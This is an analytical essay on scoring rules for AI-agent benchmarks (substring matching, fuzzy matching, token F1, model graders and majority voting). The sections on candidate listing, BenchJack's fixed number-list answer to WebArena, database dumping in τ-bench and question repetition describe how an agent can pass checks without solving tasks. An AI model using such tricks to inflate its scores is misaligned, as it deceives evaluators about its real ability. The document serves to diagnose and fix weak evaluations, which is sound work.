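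An honest agent could report the wrong entity by confusing two rows of an order table. The designer could require a longer string that ties the amount to the order, such as "order 18 cost $40", but most correct answers would phrase it differently and fail. Forbidden strings help if the designer lists the amounts of the neighbouring orders. They cannot catch swapped counts, such as "5 cancelled, 2 completed" instead of "2 cancelled, 5 completed", because both answers contain the same words.

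Whole-word matching prevents a required number from matching inside a **longer number**, provided the splitter treats decimals and minus signs sensibly. This matters as much for money amounts as for small counts, since "54.04" also occurs in "154.04". Zhu and colleagues mention τ-bench tasks whose required text is as trivial as "4". Under character containment, almost any flight number or price with a 4 in it would satisfy that requirement. Whole-word matching would accept only a standalone 4, but a reply about an airline booking may well contain one, for instance in a date.

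A reply that correctly names Paris as the capital but adds a false population figure can pass a substring check. Whether that pass is a false positive depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A NIST assessor would probably accept the reply, because the false figure doesn't obscure the answer. "Paris or possibly Lyon" is different, because a reader can't tell which city the agent is proposing. Zhu and colleagues consider it a flaw in WebArena that an agent can succeed with irrelevant information in its answer. If the designer wants the whole reply to be true, a list of strings is not enough, because it can't cover every possible false statement.

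Four of the five cases need a checker that can interpret the sentence. Andreux and colleagues therefore replaced WebArena's string rules with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 calls, partly to penalize answers that had passed the must_include check only because they contained the required string.

### Adding text never turns a pass into a fail

Most of these cases occur because an answer that passes under character containment still passes when any text is added before or after it.

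1. Since a passes, every N(rᵢ) occurs in N(a).
2. Since b contains a, N(a) occurs in N(b), so every N(rᵢ) occurs in N(b) and b passes.

The second line assumes that the normalizer treats *a* the same way whatever text surrounds it. Simple lowercasing meets this assumption for English text. The SQuAD rule meets it if the agent adds separate words, but not if it attaches single letters to *a*. For example, the answer "He", the symbol for helium, passes against the reference "He", but adding a T in front makes it "The", which the rule deletes as an article.

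Under whole-word containment, adding separate words to a passing answer does not make it fail, because the original words are still there. Adding a character can make it fail by changing a word. If the reference is "4", whole-word containment passes "4" and fails "40", while character containment passes both.

The argument also holds when a check requires several strings or allows alternatives for each, because the longer answer still contains the strings that made the shorter one pass.

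Under a required-substring check, added text can turn a fail into a pass but not a pass into a fail. If the required string is "Paris", the answer "Lyon" fails but "Lyon or Paris" passes, so an unsure agent loses nothing by adding a second guess. Agents can benefit from this without intending to cheat. An agent that lists every order it looked at before settling on the wrong one will sometimes pass because the list contains the right amount, while an agent that makes the same mistake but gives only the wrong amount will fail. Exact match instead discourages extra text, because any that survives normalization makes a passing answer fail.

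A length cap breaks the property, because a passing answer at the limit fails if the agent adds one more character. The proof still applies below the limit. Wang and colleagues added a cap of 4 KB to WebArena, or roughly 4,000 characters, which is enough to list every whole number from 0 to 999. If the code cuts off the end of an overlong answer instead of failing it, only text before the reference can make a passing answer fail, by pushing the reference past the limit.

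Tightening the cap on answer length brings the check closer to exact match. If the normalized answer can be no longer than the normalized reference, only an exact match passes. A cap a few words longer would accept "The capital is Paris" and reject a list of ten cities. It would also reject a correct answer with two sentences of explanation, which is the kind of false negative that checking for inclusion was supposed to prevent.

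Forbidden strings break the property in a different way, because adding a wrong guess can make a passing answer fail. If "Lyon" is on the list, "Paris" passes but "Paris or Lyon" fails. This applies only to wrong answers that the designer thought of, so "Paris or Marseille" still passes unless "Marseille" is also on the list.

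## Fuzzy matching

Developers use the name "fuzzy match" for three different methods. Edit similarity compares characters, token F1 compares words, and a model grader judges whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. In OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, the function `fuzzy_match` compares characters, while WebArena's function of the same name uses GPT-4 as the grader.

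### Comparing characters

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. OSWorld uses a software library, RapidFuzz, whose basic measure allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character takes two changes. For strings of m and n characters with edit distance d,

edit similarity = 1 − d/(m + n)

Identical strings score 1, and strings with no characters in common score 0.

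Suppose a task asks when an order arrived, and the reference is "Delivered 12 May 2023". An agent misreads the page and answers "Delivered 13 May 2023". Both strings have 21 characters, and turning "13" into "12" takes one deletion and one insertion. The similarity is therefore 1 − 2/42, or 0.952, although the date is wrong. The better-known Levenshtein distance counts a replacement as one change. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same similarity here, 1 − 1/21.

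OSWorld's function originally returned the raw similarity as the score. Wang and colleagues point out that this gave partial credit for near misses. The wrong date would have scored 0.95. A completely wrong answer could also get credit. "Madrid" scores 0.55 against "Paris" because both contain the letters a, r and i in that order. Averages of such scores are hard to interpret, since a mean of 0.95 could come from an agent that gets 95% of its answers right or from one that gets a digit wrong every time.

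Wang and colleagues' patched copy of OSWorld requires a similarity of at least 0.95. "Madrid" now fails, but the wrong delivery date still passes. Replacing one character in a string of n characters leaves a similarity of 1 − 1/n, so one wrong character passes in strings of 20 or more characters, and two pass in strings of 40 or more. An added digit lowers the similarity less than a changed one, so "3650 orders" passes against "365 orders". For references of nine characters or fewer, only an exact match passes, so "778 m" still fails against "778m".

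A different threshold would not solve the problem. "Delivered on May 12, 2023" is correct but has a similarity of only 0.83, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the wrong date. Edit similarity gives every character the same weight, but a changed letter in a name is often a typo, while a changed digit makes a different date or price. The method suits tasks where the agent transcribes a long passage and a missing letter does little harm, but it works poorly for prices, counts and dates.

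### Comparing words

Token F1 treats each string as a collection of words. If the answer has p words, the reference has q, and they share w, then precision is w/p and recall is w/q. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2w/(p + q)

The SQuAD script reports this score alongside exact match and normalizes the text the same way before computing either. In the delivery example, the answer and the reference have four words each and share three, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

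The table compares several answers with the reference "Delivered 12 May 2023". Edit similarity uses the strings as written, and F1 uses the SQuAD rule.

| Agent's answer | Correct? | Edit similarity | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered 13 May 2023 | no | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Delivered on May 12, 2023 | yes | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 12 May 2023 | yes | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 2023-05-12 | yes | 0.26 | 0 |

A wrong digit lowers the score more under F1 because the whole word stops matching. If the reference is a single number, any wrong digit gives a score of 0. In a longer reference, a wrong digit has less effect because the other words still match. Against "Order 187 was delivered on 12 May 2023", an answer that changes only the day scores 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 would separate the first three rows of the table correctly, but it would pass this answer. The last row scores 0 because the SQuAD rule deletes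 the hyphens and joins the date into one word, "20230512".

F1 also ignores word order, so "5 cancelled, 2 completed" scores 1 against "2 cancelled, 5 completed". It would also pass a substring check. Adding a negation to a long answer lowers the score very little. With "not" added before "delivered", the sentence about order 187 still scores 0.94.

Extra words lower an F1 score, which is the main difference from a required-substring check. "The capital is Paris" scores 0.5 against "Paris", because the rule drops "The" and two of the remaining three words are not in the reference. F1 therefore discourages padding, but it also penalizes correct answers written as full sentences. Researchers usually average F1 over all questions, and some use it as a reward in training. A mean of 0.75 could come from an agent that answers three quarters of the questions perfectly and scores zero on the rest,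 or from one that gets one word in four wrong in every answer.

### WebArena's model grader

According to Zhou and colleagues, WebArena's fuzzy_match prompts GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) to help a teacher grade a student. The prompt contains the task instruction as the question, the reference answer, and the agent's answer, presented as the student's. It also defines "N/A" as meaning that a task is not achievable. It does not include the web pages or the agent's clicks.

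The grader must judge the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct". The code scores "correct" as 1 and the other two verdicts as 0, so two graders that disagree only about whether an answer is partially or fully correct will give it different scores.

Some tasks need more than one comparison. For a task that asks for walking and driving times between two places, WebArena stores "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" and calls fuzzy_match for each. An agent that swaps the two times would pass a check that only looks for "2h58min" and "21min", but a grader can detect that each time is paired with the wrong mode of travel.

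Unlike normalization, a grader can also apply one-way rules. *WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that tests agents on live websites, gives its grader a rule as well as an answer. "Brooklyn" should score 0 if the rule is that the place must be New York, but 1 if the place only has to be in New York. The same approach would handle the fungal infection example.

Unlike WebArena, WebCanvas lets the grader give partial credit, as a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places. In one example, where the user is looking for red clothes, "bright red clothing" could score 0.85 and "green clothes" should score 0.5. A designer may want to reward an agent for finding the right kind of product, but a user who asked for red clothes would consider green ones a failure. A grader also probably can't score to two decimal places reliably, since nothing in the prompt distinguishes 0.85 from 0.80.

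### BrowseComp's grader

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a model grader throughout. The reference answers are short, often a name or a title, but the agent can add an explanation. The grader receives the question, the agent's whole response and the reference answer. It works in three steps:

1. It copies the final answer out of the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one.
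2. It explains whether that answer differs from the reference in a way that matters. The prompt tells it not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer.
3. It answers yes or no to whether the two match.

Extracting the answer first helps with cases that a substring check gets wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the grader should reject "Paris. Correction: it is Lyon" because the final answer is Lyon. "Paris or possibly Lyon" contains no single final answer. The grader can also ignore any city that the agent mentions only while explaining its search.

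The prompt allows a small margin of error for numerical answers but does not specify its size. A grader can reasonably accept 12.4 km when the reference is 12.5 km, but should not accept the year 1987 when the reference is 1988, although the relative difference is much smaller. A designer could avoid leaving this to the grader by storing a tolerance with each numerical reference, set to zero for years and counts.

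### How often graders agree with people

Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of WebArena's grading decisions by hand and agreed with 39. Of the 82 examples that need the GPT-4 grader, 49 have a date or a duration as the answer. To test the grader on these types of answer, they wrote a program that produced correct answers in different formats, and they drew wrong answers at random. GPT-4 and a later version, gpt-4-1106-preview, both judged all 900 date examples and all 900 duration examples correctly.

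These results show that GPT-4 can recognize a date in an unfamiliar format. They are weaker evidence about near misses, because a randomly drawn date usually differs from the reference in several places. The sample is also small. With one disagreement in 40, a 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 0.4% to 13%.

Zhu and colleagues found that the grader accepted a wrong answer to a task about travel time. The task asked how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard University and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference was 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk took 45 minutes and the drive 8 minutes, which add up to 53 minutes, but it didn't give a total. To reject this answer, the grader would have had to add the two times before comparing, which the tests on dates and durations did not require. Zhu and colleagues also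 found that the grader accepts empty replies on tasks whose reference is "N/A".

Miyai and colleagues kept the fuzzy_match rule for WebChoreArena but used GPT-4o as the grader. GPT-4o agreed with people on 70 of 72 verdicts (97.2%), and both disagreements were over abbreviated product names. The confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 1% to 10%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because the verdicts came from only 24 tasks. Whether an abbreviated name is good enough is partly a matter of opinion, since it depends on whether the shop sells another product with a similar name.

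Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of model-based evaluation at 5–10%. This is higher than the disagreement rates in the two small tests, but it covers more than comparisons of short answers. Grading an agent's whole run is harder, because the grader must decide from the recorded steps whether the agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested 12 such graders on 1,302 expert-reviewed runs from five benchmarks, and no grader was best on all five. A designer therefore can't safely choose a grader just because it did well on someone else's benchmark.

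### Changing the grader changes the score

Unlike an exact-match result, a model grader's verdict depends on which model is used. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, while Andreux and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the same benchmark. If the newer model is stricter about partly correct answers, an agent it grades can score lower than an older agent without being worse. Companies also retire old models, after which nobody can run the original check on a new agent.

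How much grader errors change an agent's score depends on how many tasks use the grader. In the original WebArena, 82 of the 812 tasks need it. If it errs on 5–10% of those tasks, and every error goes in the same direction, the score moves by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Andreux and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 for the string-matching tasks. Across the 335 string-only tasks that Wang and colleagues counted, the same error rate could move the score by about 2 to 4 points, which is enough to reorder agents with similar scores on a leaderboard.

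Corrections to the benchmark also make scores harder to compare. Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels, for example changing a reference answer from 24 orders to 21. Their agent, Surfer 2, scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks. Both scores come from model grading, so they don't measure how much replacing the string checks changed the result.

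Researchers who save the agents' answers can run the old and new graders on the same answers and report both scores, which shows how much of a gain comes from the grader. They should also publish the grader's exact model version and prompt, since a change to either can change a verdict.

### Five votes from one model

The same model can give different verdicts on the same answer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Andreux and colleagues report that their graders' verdicts varied substantially even at temperature 0, which should remove most of the randomness. They therefore ran GPT-4.1 five times on each answer and took the majority verdict.

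Majority voting is meant to reduce variance and the bias of a single grader. The other goals were to catch accidental substring matches and tolerate harmless differences in wording, but one call to a language model could do both.

Voting helps greatly if the graders make independent errors, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make the others more likely to misjudge the same answer. If each grader errs on 10% of answers, at least three of the five are wrong with probability

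10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009

The error rate falls from 10% to just under 1%. With individual error rates of 5%, it falls to about 0.1%.

Five calls to one model with one prompt are unlikely to be independent in this sense. If the model misjudges an answer once, it will probably misjudge it again. Suppose that, of the 10% error rate, 8 percentage points come from answers the model always misjudges and 2 come from chance errors. Voting removes nearly all the chance errors and none of the others, so the error rate only falls to about 8%. Voting can even raise the error rate on a difficult answer. If the model misjudges an answer 60% of the time, a majority of five calls misjudges it 68% of the time.

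Voting can therefore make a score more repeatable without making it much more accurate. It reduces the variance that Andreux and colleagues observed, but it cannot correct a bias that all five calls share. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, although they could still misread the same ambiguous reference. A designer can check this by having people grade a sample of answers and counting how often several of the models are wrong about the same answer.

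### When to use a grader

Model graders are most useful when a correct answer can take many forms, or when the check has to connect a number to the right journey or order. They are less useful for a bare count or an order number, where code can compare the values and will never accept 53 for 63. Text in the agent's answer can also sway a grader's verdict. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that WebArena Verified replaced its model graders with deterministic checks for stability and reproducibility.

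A designer can also combine a string check with the grader, and the type of string check determines which answers the grader should review. Exact match's errors are mostly false negatives, so it makes sense to send the answers it rejects to the grader, as Hazy Research's code does. The grader can then accept a correct answer written as a full sentence, but it can also add false positives. A substring check makes many of its errors among the answers it passes, such as negations and wrong entities, so the grader should review those answers. This can remove false positives, but the grader may also reject some correct answers.

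In either arrangement, the designer has to measure how well the grader works. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes evidence of the grader's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. If people check 150 randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 2%. A second sample should consist of near misses, such as answers with one changed digit or two swapped names, because a random sample may contain few of them.

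The designer should report errors on correct and incorrect answers separately. If an agent gets 90% of a benchmark's questions wrong, a grader that rejects every answer matches human grading 90% of the time, but its false-negative rate is 100%.

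## Passing by listing many candidates

An agent that cannot decide between several answers can use candidate listing, which means putting them all in its final answer so that one matches the reference. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that names the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney". A required-substring check for "Canberra" passes this answer, and it would also pass a list of every city in the country.

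### What counts as candidate listing

Candidate listing means giving several values when at most one can be right, which is different from answering a question that calls for a list. For example, DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of 900 questions for research agents, includes a question whose answer is every country that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85% in 2023. An agent that names five countries is claiming that all five qualify.

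An agent may also write the same value in more than one form, as in "80 minutes (1 hour 20 minutes)". The two forms are right or wrong together, so the second isn't another guess. It only helps a correct answer match a reference that uses the other form.

Honest hedging is harder to distinguish from listing. An agent that answers "The order arrived on 12 May, although the confirmation email says 13 May" commits to one date and explains the doubt, while one that answers "12 May or 13 May" leaves the user to choose. A required-substring check passes both answers, whichever date is the reference. Gupta and colleagues call any response that contains every correct item along with some wrong ones "hedging", which could cover both.

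A reader also can't tell from the answer why an agent listed several candidates. The agent may have learned that lists score well, or it may have found two pages with conflicting information. Gupta and colleagues attribute "Canberra or Sydney" to popularity bias, since Sydney is the better-known city. They describe another agent, which named both Brazil and Italy as winners of the 1994 World Cup, as avoiding a conflict. Neither explanation requires an intention to cheat, and a scoring rule can only be based on the form of the answer.

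### What a list earns

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, and an agent's candidates are right with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. If the agent lists the k most likely candidates, the probability that the right answer is among them is Sₖ = p₁ + … + pₖ.

Under exact match, a single answer passes with probability p₁, but a list of two or more answers never passes because it does not equal the reference.

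Under a required-substring check, the list passes whenever it contains the right answer, so its expected score is Sₖ. Each further candidate raises the expected score by the probability that it is correct, and the added text never turns a pass into a fail.

Token F1 falls between the two. If the reference and all the candidates are single words, a list with the right answer in it shares one word with the reference. Precision is 1/k, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/(k + 1). A list without the right answer scores 0, so

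expected F1 = 2Sₖ/(k + 1)

The table gives the expected scores for an agent whose three best candidates have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15.

| Candidates listed | Exact match | Required substring | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

The agent more than doubles its score on the required-substring check by listing all three candidates, without having any more information. Its F1 score is highest when it lists two.

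Listing two candidates gives a higher expected F1 than listing one if 2(p₁ + p₂)/3 > p₁, which simplifies to p₂ > p₁/2. In the example, 0.30 is more than half of 0.40, so the agent gains by listing both. More generally, an agent that has listed k candidates with total probability Sₖ gains from adding another if the new one's probability exceeds Sₖ/(k + 1). The third candidate would need a probability above 0.70/3, or about 0.233, but its probability is 0.15.

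F1 also limits how much an agent can gain by listing candidates. No candidate is more likely than the first, so Sₖ is at most kp₁, and the expected score is at most 2k/(k + 1) times p₁. A list's expected score is therefore always less than double that of a single answer. The gain is largest when the candidates are equally likely. With ten such candidates, one answer scores 0.10 on average and all ten together score 0.18.

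These figures assume the list contains only the candidates, with no other words. In "Paris or Lyon", the word "or" lowers precision, so F1 is 0.5 if one of the cities is right. Joining the two most likely candidates in the example with "or" would therefore score 0.35 on average, less than the first candidate alone.

Multi-word candidates behave differently if they share words. Suppose an agent considers 12 May 2023 and 13 May 2023 equally likely. Either date alone scores 1 if it is right and 0.667 if it is wrong, because two of the three words still match. The average is 0.833. The answer "12 13 May 2023" is not a valid date, but it scores 0.857 whichever date is right.

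If a model grader accepts a list containing the right answer with probability q, the expected score is qSₖ. In the example, listing three candidates then has a higher expected score than giving one if q is above 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. The agent would still score slightly higher on average by listing three if the grader rejected half of these lists.

### How much real agents could gain

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating the gain. The benchmark has 70 questions about scanned US Treasury publications, each with one number as its answer. Ten agents attempted every question three times, and the paper reports how often each agent was right in a single attempt and how many questions it got right at least once in three attempts.

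An agent could also reach the second figure by listing candidates. If it ran three times and wrote all three numbers in its final answer, a check that accepted any number in that answer would pass it on exactly the questions counted in that figure. The benchmark's own grader doesn't work this way, but the difference between the two figures shows how much such a check would raise the agent's score.

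| Agent | One answer | All three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7% | 30.0% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would gain 20 percentage points by listing its answers, enough to overtake GPT-6.1 Sol if Sol gave only one. The gains would be larger if each agent's answers varied more between attempts, but Tambi and colleagues found that an agent usually solves a question in all three attempts or in none, and often repeats the same wrong number.

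Pooling the agents makes it even clearer that finding the right number somewhere among the candidates is much easier than choosing it. Over all 30 attempts per question, at least one was right on 68 of the 70 questions. The most common answer was wrong on 20 questions, so an agent that had to commit to it would solve at most 50.

Listing several candidates can let an agent skip the work a question is meant to test. One question asks for the 1945 balance of certain unemployment accounts, which was $6,679,298,407.45. In the scan, the 8 in "298" is faint and looks like a 6, but an agent can settle the digit because other totals on the page imply the same balance. The question tests whether the agent makes that comparison. Of the 30 attempts, 11 gave the right number and 16 gave the number with a 6. If those 27 attempts had each given both numbers, a required-substring check would have passed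 them all without requiring the comparison.

### A fixed answer for WebArena

An agent that lists enough candidates can pass without looking anything up. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that their auditing system, BenchJack, could give the same answer on every WebArena task: the whole numbers from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a".

A coding agent then patched the benchmark, adding the 4 KB cap on answers among other changes. When BenchJack audited the patched version, it produced much the same answer, with a few more short replies such as "none", "done" and "unknown". That answer still passed 52 of the 812 tasks (6.4%) through string matching alone. Each of those tasks has a single short reference answer, such as "6" for a question that begins "How many" or "Yes" for a yes-or-no question.

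WebArena's whole-word guard applies to exactly these tasks, but it only stops a number from matching inside a longer one. Every number in BenchJack's list is a whole word, and the guard does not limit how many other numbers an answer can contain.

The guard makes the list longer. If the code accepted any run of characters, the numbers could overlap, and a suitably arranged string of 1,002 digits would contain every number from 0 to 999. Written as separate words, the same numbers take 2,890 digits and 999 spaces, or 3,889 characters. The ten short replies add 49, bringing the total to 3,938. This fits under the cap, which is 4,000 or 4,096 characters depending on the definition of a kilobyte.

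An agent that gave only this answer would come last on any leaderboard. A capable agent could gain more by using it only on short-answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it would otherwise fail 30% of the 52 tasks, the list would add about 16 passes, or two percentage points, to its score.

Wang and colleagues alternated between auditing and patching, and the share of WebArena tasks that BenchJack could pass without doing them fell to 0% within three rounds. This is good evidence that the patched checks resist the attacks BenchJack can find, but other attacks may exist. A check that rejected every answer would also reach 0%, so the designer still has to test how many correct answers the patched check accepts.

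For short references, Wang and colleagues recommend exact or nearly exact matching instead of substring matching. Exact matching would reject the number list on all 52 tasks, but it would also reject correct answers written as full sentences.

Wang and colleagues do not show that models use such exploits unprompted in ordinary evaluation runs, and they acknowledge that some may be hard for a model to construct. An agent under test normally sees only the task, not the scoring code that BenchJack can read, so it would have to guess that the check is lenient or learn this from rewards during training.

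There is better evidence for milder listing. Gupta and colleagues observed agents giving too many low-confidence answers on DeepSearchQA. The benchmark focuses on questions that ask for complete lists, where an agent has to judge when to stop searching, so this is weaker evidence about questions with a single answer.

### Reproducing the database in τ-bench

An agent can also list candidates by copying its source. Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with an agent that simply output all the data. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. They say in their summary of findings that letting agents list every possible answer overestimates performance by 40%.

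Most of that 40% comes from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, not from listing. The agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and, according to the paper's appendix, 6.0% of the retail tasks. The agent that outputs the data also passes all of these, because printing the data leaves the database unchanged.

Listing adds the tasks whose required string appears word for word in the database. Zhu and colleagues put these at 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, and the figures add up exactly:

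| Source of the passes | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the database unchanged | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputting the required text | 2% | 3.6% |
| Total | 40% | 9.6% |

The airline set has 50 tasks, so its 2% is one task. In retail, listing accounts for more than a third of the undeserved passes. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same research, Zhu treats exhaustive listing and doing nothing as separate problems. Zhu also notes that the inactive agent's 38% is higher than the 35% scored by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model.

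A cap on message length could stop an agent from printing the database, but it would remove only the 2%. To remove the 38%, the benchmark has to check that the agent looked up the ticket and refused the request for the right reason.

Repeating the test would not expose either trivial agent. To measure reliability, τ-bench also reports the share of tasks that an agent passes in all k trials, which can only stay the same or fall as k grows. Both trivial agents do the same thing each time, so their scores stay at 38% and 40% for any k, while an agent that works on the tasks but sometimes makes mistakes falls further behind them.

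Copying works on so few tasks partly because many required strings have to be calculated. If a customer asks how much two options would save, the answer is a difference between prices, which may not be in the database. Tambi and colleagues used this protection deliberately. For most of their questions, a program confirmed that no document in the archive contains the answer.

A long, distinctive reference answer, such as the product name "Quest Lumaflex Band", protects a substring check against guessing but not against copying. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent could pass WebArena's substring checks by reproducing the content of the website, and a copy of the shop's catalogue would include the product name. The agent would still have to find a page with the name on it, so passing this way shows some ability to navigate, but not to identify the best seller.

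### Comparing defences

A benchmark can specify where the answer goes, limit its length, score only part of it or deduct points for extra items. The table applies each defence to the agent with candidate probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, assuming that the code can separate one candidate from the next.

| Scoring rule | One candidate | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required substring in one answer slot | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
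| Required substring with a 4 KB cap | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| First value only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F1 over the set of answers | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.425 |
| Set must equal the reference set | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Required substring, minus 0.5 per extra item | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

An answer slot, such as the marked line that GAIA requires, lets the check ignore everything the agent wrote earlier. But an agent can still put a list in the slot, so the check also needs a rule about what the slot may contain. WebArena agents, for example, give their answer inside a single stop action, and BenchJack put its thousand numbers there.

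A length cap is a poor choice for that rule. The digits from 0 to 9 with spaces between them take 19 characters, the same as "Quest Lumaflex Band", so any cap that allows the product name also allows all ten digits. A cap of 100 characters allows every whole number from 0 to 36. A separate cap for each task would have to be nearly as strict as exact match.

TreasuryQA Bench grades only the first value. Its instructions require the agent to end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". The grader finds the last such line and discards numbers that belong to a file name, follow a word such as "page" or "table", or give the year in a phrase such as "fiscal year 1980". It then compares the first remaining number with an accepted range. Otherwise, an answer that mentioned its source before the figure could fail because the grader checked a page number instead.

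Under this rule, a list passes if its first number is right, although Tambi and colleagues describe the rule as making lists fail. An agent therefore can't improve its chances by adding candidates, but it can add a caveat without being penalized. For example, the right answer to a question about Census Bureau spending is 9.11%, but a misprinted subtotal leads to 9.13%. An agent that writes "9.11% (9.13% from the printed subtotal)" would pass, although exact match would reject that answer.

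The rule has an exception for corrections. If the line contains a phrase such as "should be" or "instead", the grader takes the last number. As Tambi and colleagues describe it, "9.11% instead of the printed 9.13%" would fail because the last number is the printed one. Names are harder to handle, because code can't easily tell where the first one ends. For example, "Springfield, Illinois" is one place, but "Springfield, Chicago" is two. Typed lists avoid this problem because the agent marks each item separately.

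Precision is the share of submitted items that are right, and recall is the share of reference items that the agent found. DeepSearchQA combines them into an F1 score. The formula would give "Brazil and Italy" a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. But Gupta and colleagues give no partial credit on single-answer questions, where any extra candidate makes the answer a failure.

On questions that ask for a list, they do use F1 as the main score. If the reference has g items and the agent has submitted n, of which c are right, F1 is 2c/(n + g). Adding an item that is right with probability x changes the expected score to 2(c + x)/(n + 1 + g), which is higher if x is more than c/(n + g), or half the current F1.

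An agent that has found four of five countries, with no wrong ones, has an F1 of 0.889 and should add another country only if the probability that it is correct is above 0.444. If the agent has found only one of the five, again with no wrong ones, its F1 is 0.333 and the threshold falls to 0.167. Weak agents therefore have the most reason to pad their lists. F1 penalizes extra guesses only when their probability of being correct is below the threshold, although Gupta and colleagues say that it strictly penalizes agents that output many guesses.

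They also report how often the submitted set exactly matches the reference set. Under that measure, an agent gains from adding an item only if the item is more likely right than wrong. A large gap between an agent's F1 and its exact-set score can come from padding or from missing items. The share of responses that contain the whole reference set plus at least one wrong item distinguishes these two causes.

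Set scores also depend on whether the scoring code recognizes duplicates. If it treats "Myanmar" and "Burma" as different countries, an agent that writes both names loses precision for a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues found that agents often fail to merge such duplicates themselves.

A designer can instead keep the required-substring check and subtract a penalty for each item after the first. Adding a candidate then raises the expected score only if the candidate's probability exceeds the penalty. A penalty of 0.25 would be too small in the example, because the expected score would be 0.45 for listing two candidates and 0.40 for listing one. A penalty of 0.5 is always enough, since the second most likely candidate cannot have a probability above 0.5.

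If the penalty applies to every wrong item, it also affects agents that give one answer. With a penalty of 1, an agent whose best candidate has a 0.40 probability of being correct has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so it does better by leaving the answer blank. That may suit a benchmark for financial or medical questions, where a wrong figure can be worse than none. In TreasuryQA Bench, declining to answer scores the same as a wrong number, so an unsure agent always does best by guessing once.

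## Passing by repeating the question, by default answers and by format

An agent can also pass without listing guesses, by repeating a question that already contains the answer, giving the same reply to every task, or writing a value in the form the check accepts. In the last case the answer may be correct, so a pass gained through format is not always a false positive.

### Questions that contain their answers

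A comparison question names the possible answers and asks the agent to choose one. The datasets HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, both contain comparison questions. A constructed example is "Which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge?" The bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889, so the reference answer is "Brooklyn Bridge".

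The question "Which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge?" contains its reference answer, "Brooklyn Bridge", so an agent that only repeats the question passes a required-substring check. An agent that wrongly answers "Between the Eiffel Tower and the Brooklyn Bridge, the Eiffel Tower opened first" also passes. This second kind of false positive is probably more common, since language models often restate a question while answering it.

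The table shows the average score, over many questions of this form, of an agent that knows nothing about the subject. These averages apply when each option is equally likely to be right and both options have two words, with no words in common.

| Check | Repeats the question | Names both options | Picks one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Required substring | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
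| Reference at the end of the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Repeating the question earns a token F1 of 4/10, because the SQuAD rule leaves eight words of the question, two of which are in the reference. The five-word answer "Eiffel Tower or Brooklyn Bridge" scores 4/7, slightly more than choosing one of the two at random earns on average.

The third row describes the default setting of `match` in Inspect, UK AISI's framework. If the agent leaves off the question mark, its answer ends with the second option, which is right half the time. Inspect's `includes` function looks for the reference anywhere in the output, so it passes the repeated question every time. A developer who switches from `match` to `includes` can therefore double this agent's score. A model grader should reject the repeated question because it doesn't choose an option.

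HotpotQA's own metrics are exact match and token F1, so repetition becomes a serious problem only when researchers replace them with an inclusion check. Suppose they do this on a test where a fifth of the questions name both options, and an agent chooses correctly on 70% of those. If the agent mentions both options in every answer, it passes all of these questions and scores six percentage points higher (0.2 × 0.3) than an equally able agent that gives only the name it chose.

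Web tasks can have the same weakness. A constructed example is "Does the shop have more pending orders or more cancelled orders?", with the reference "pending". Most of the examples Zhou and colleagues print for WebArena are safer because the instruction does not contain the whole reference. For instance, the task about walking and driving times names both modes of travel but not the durations.

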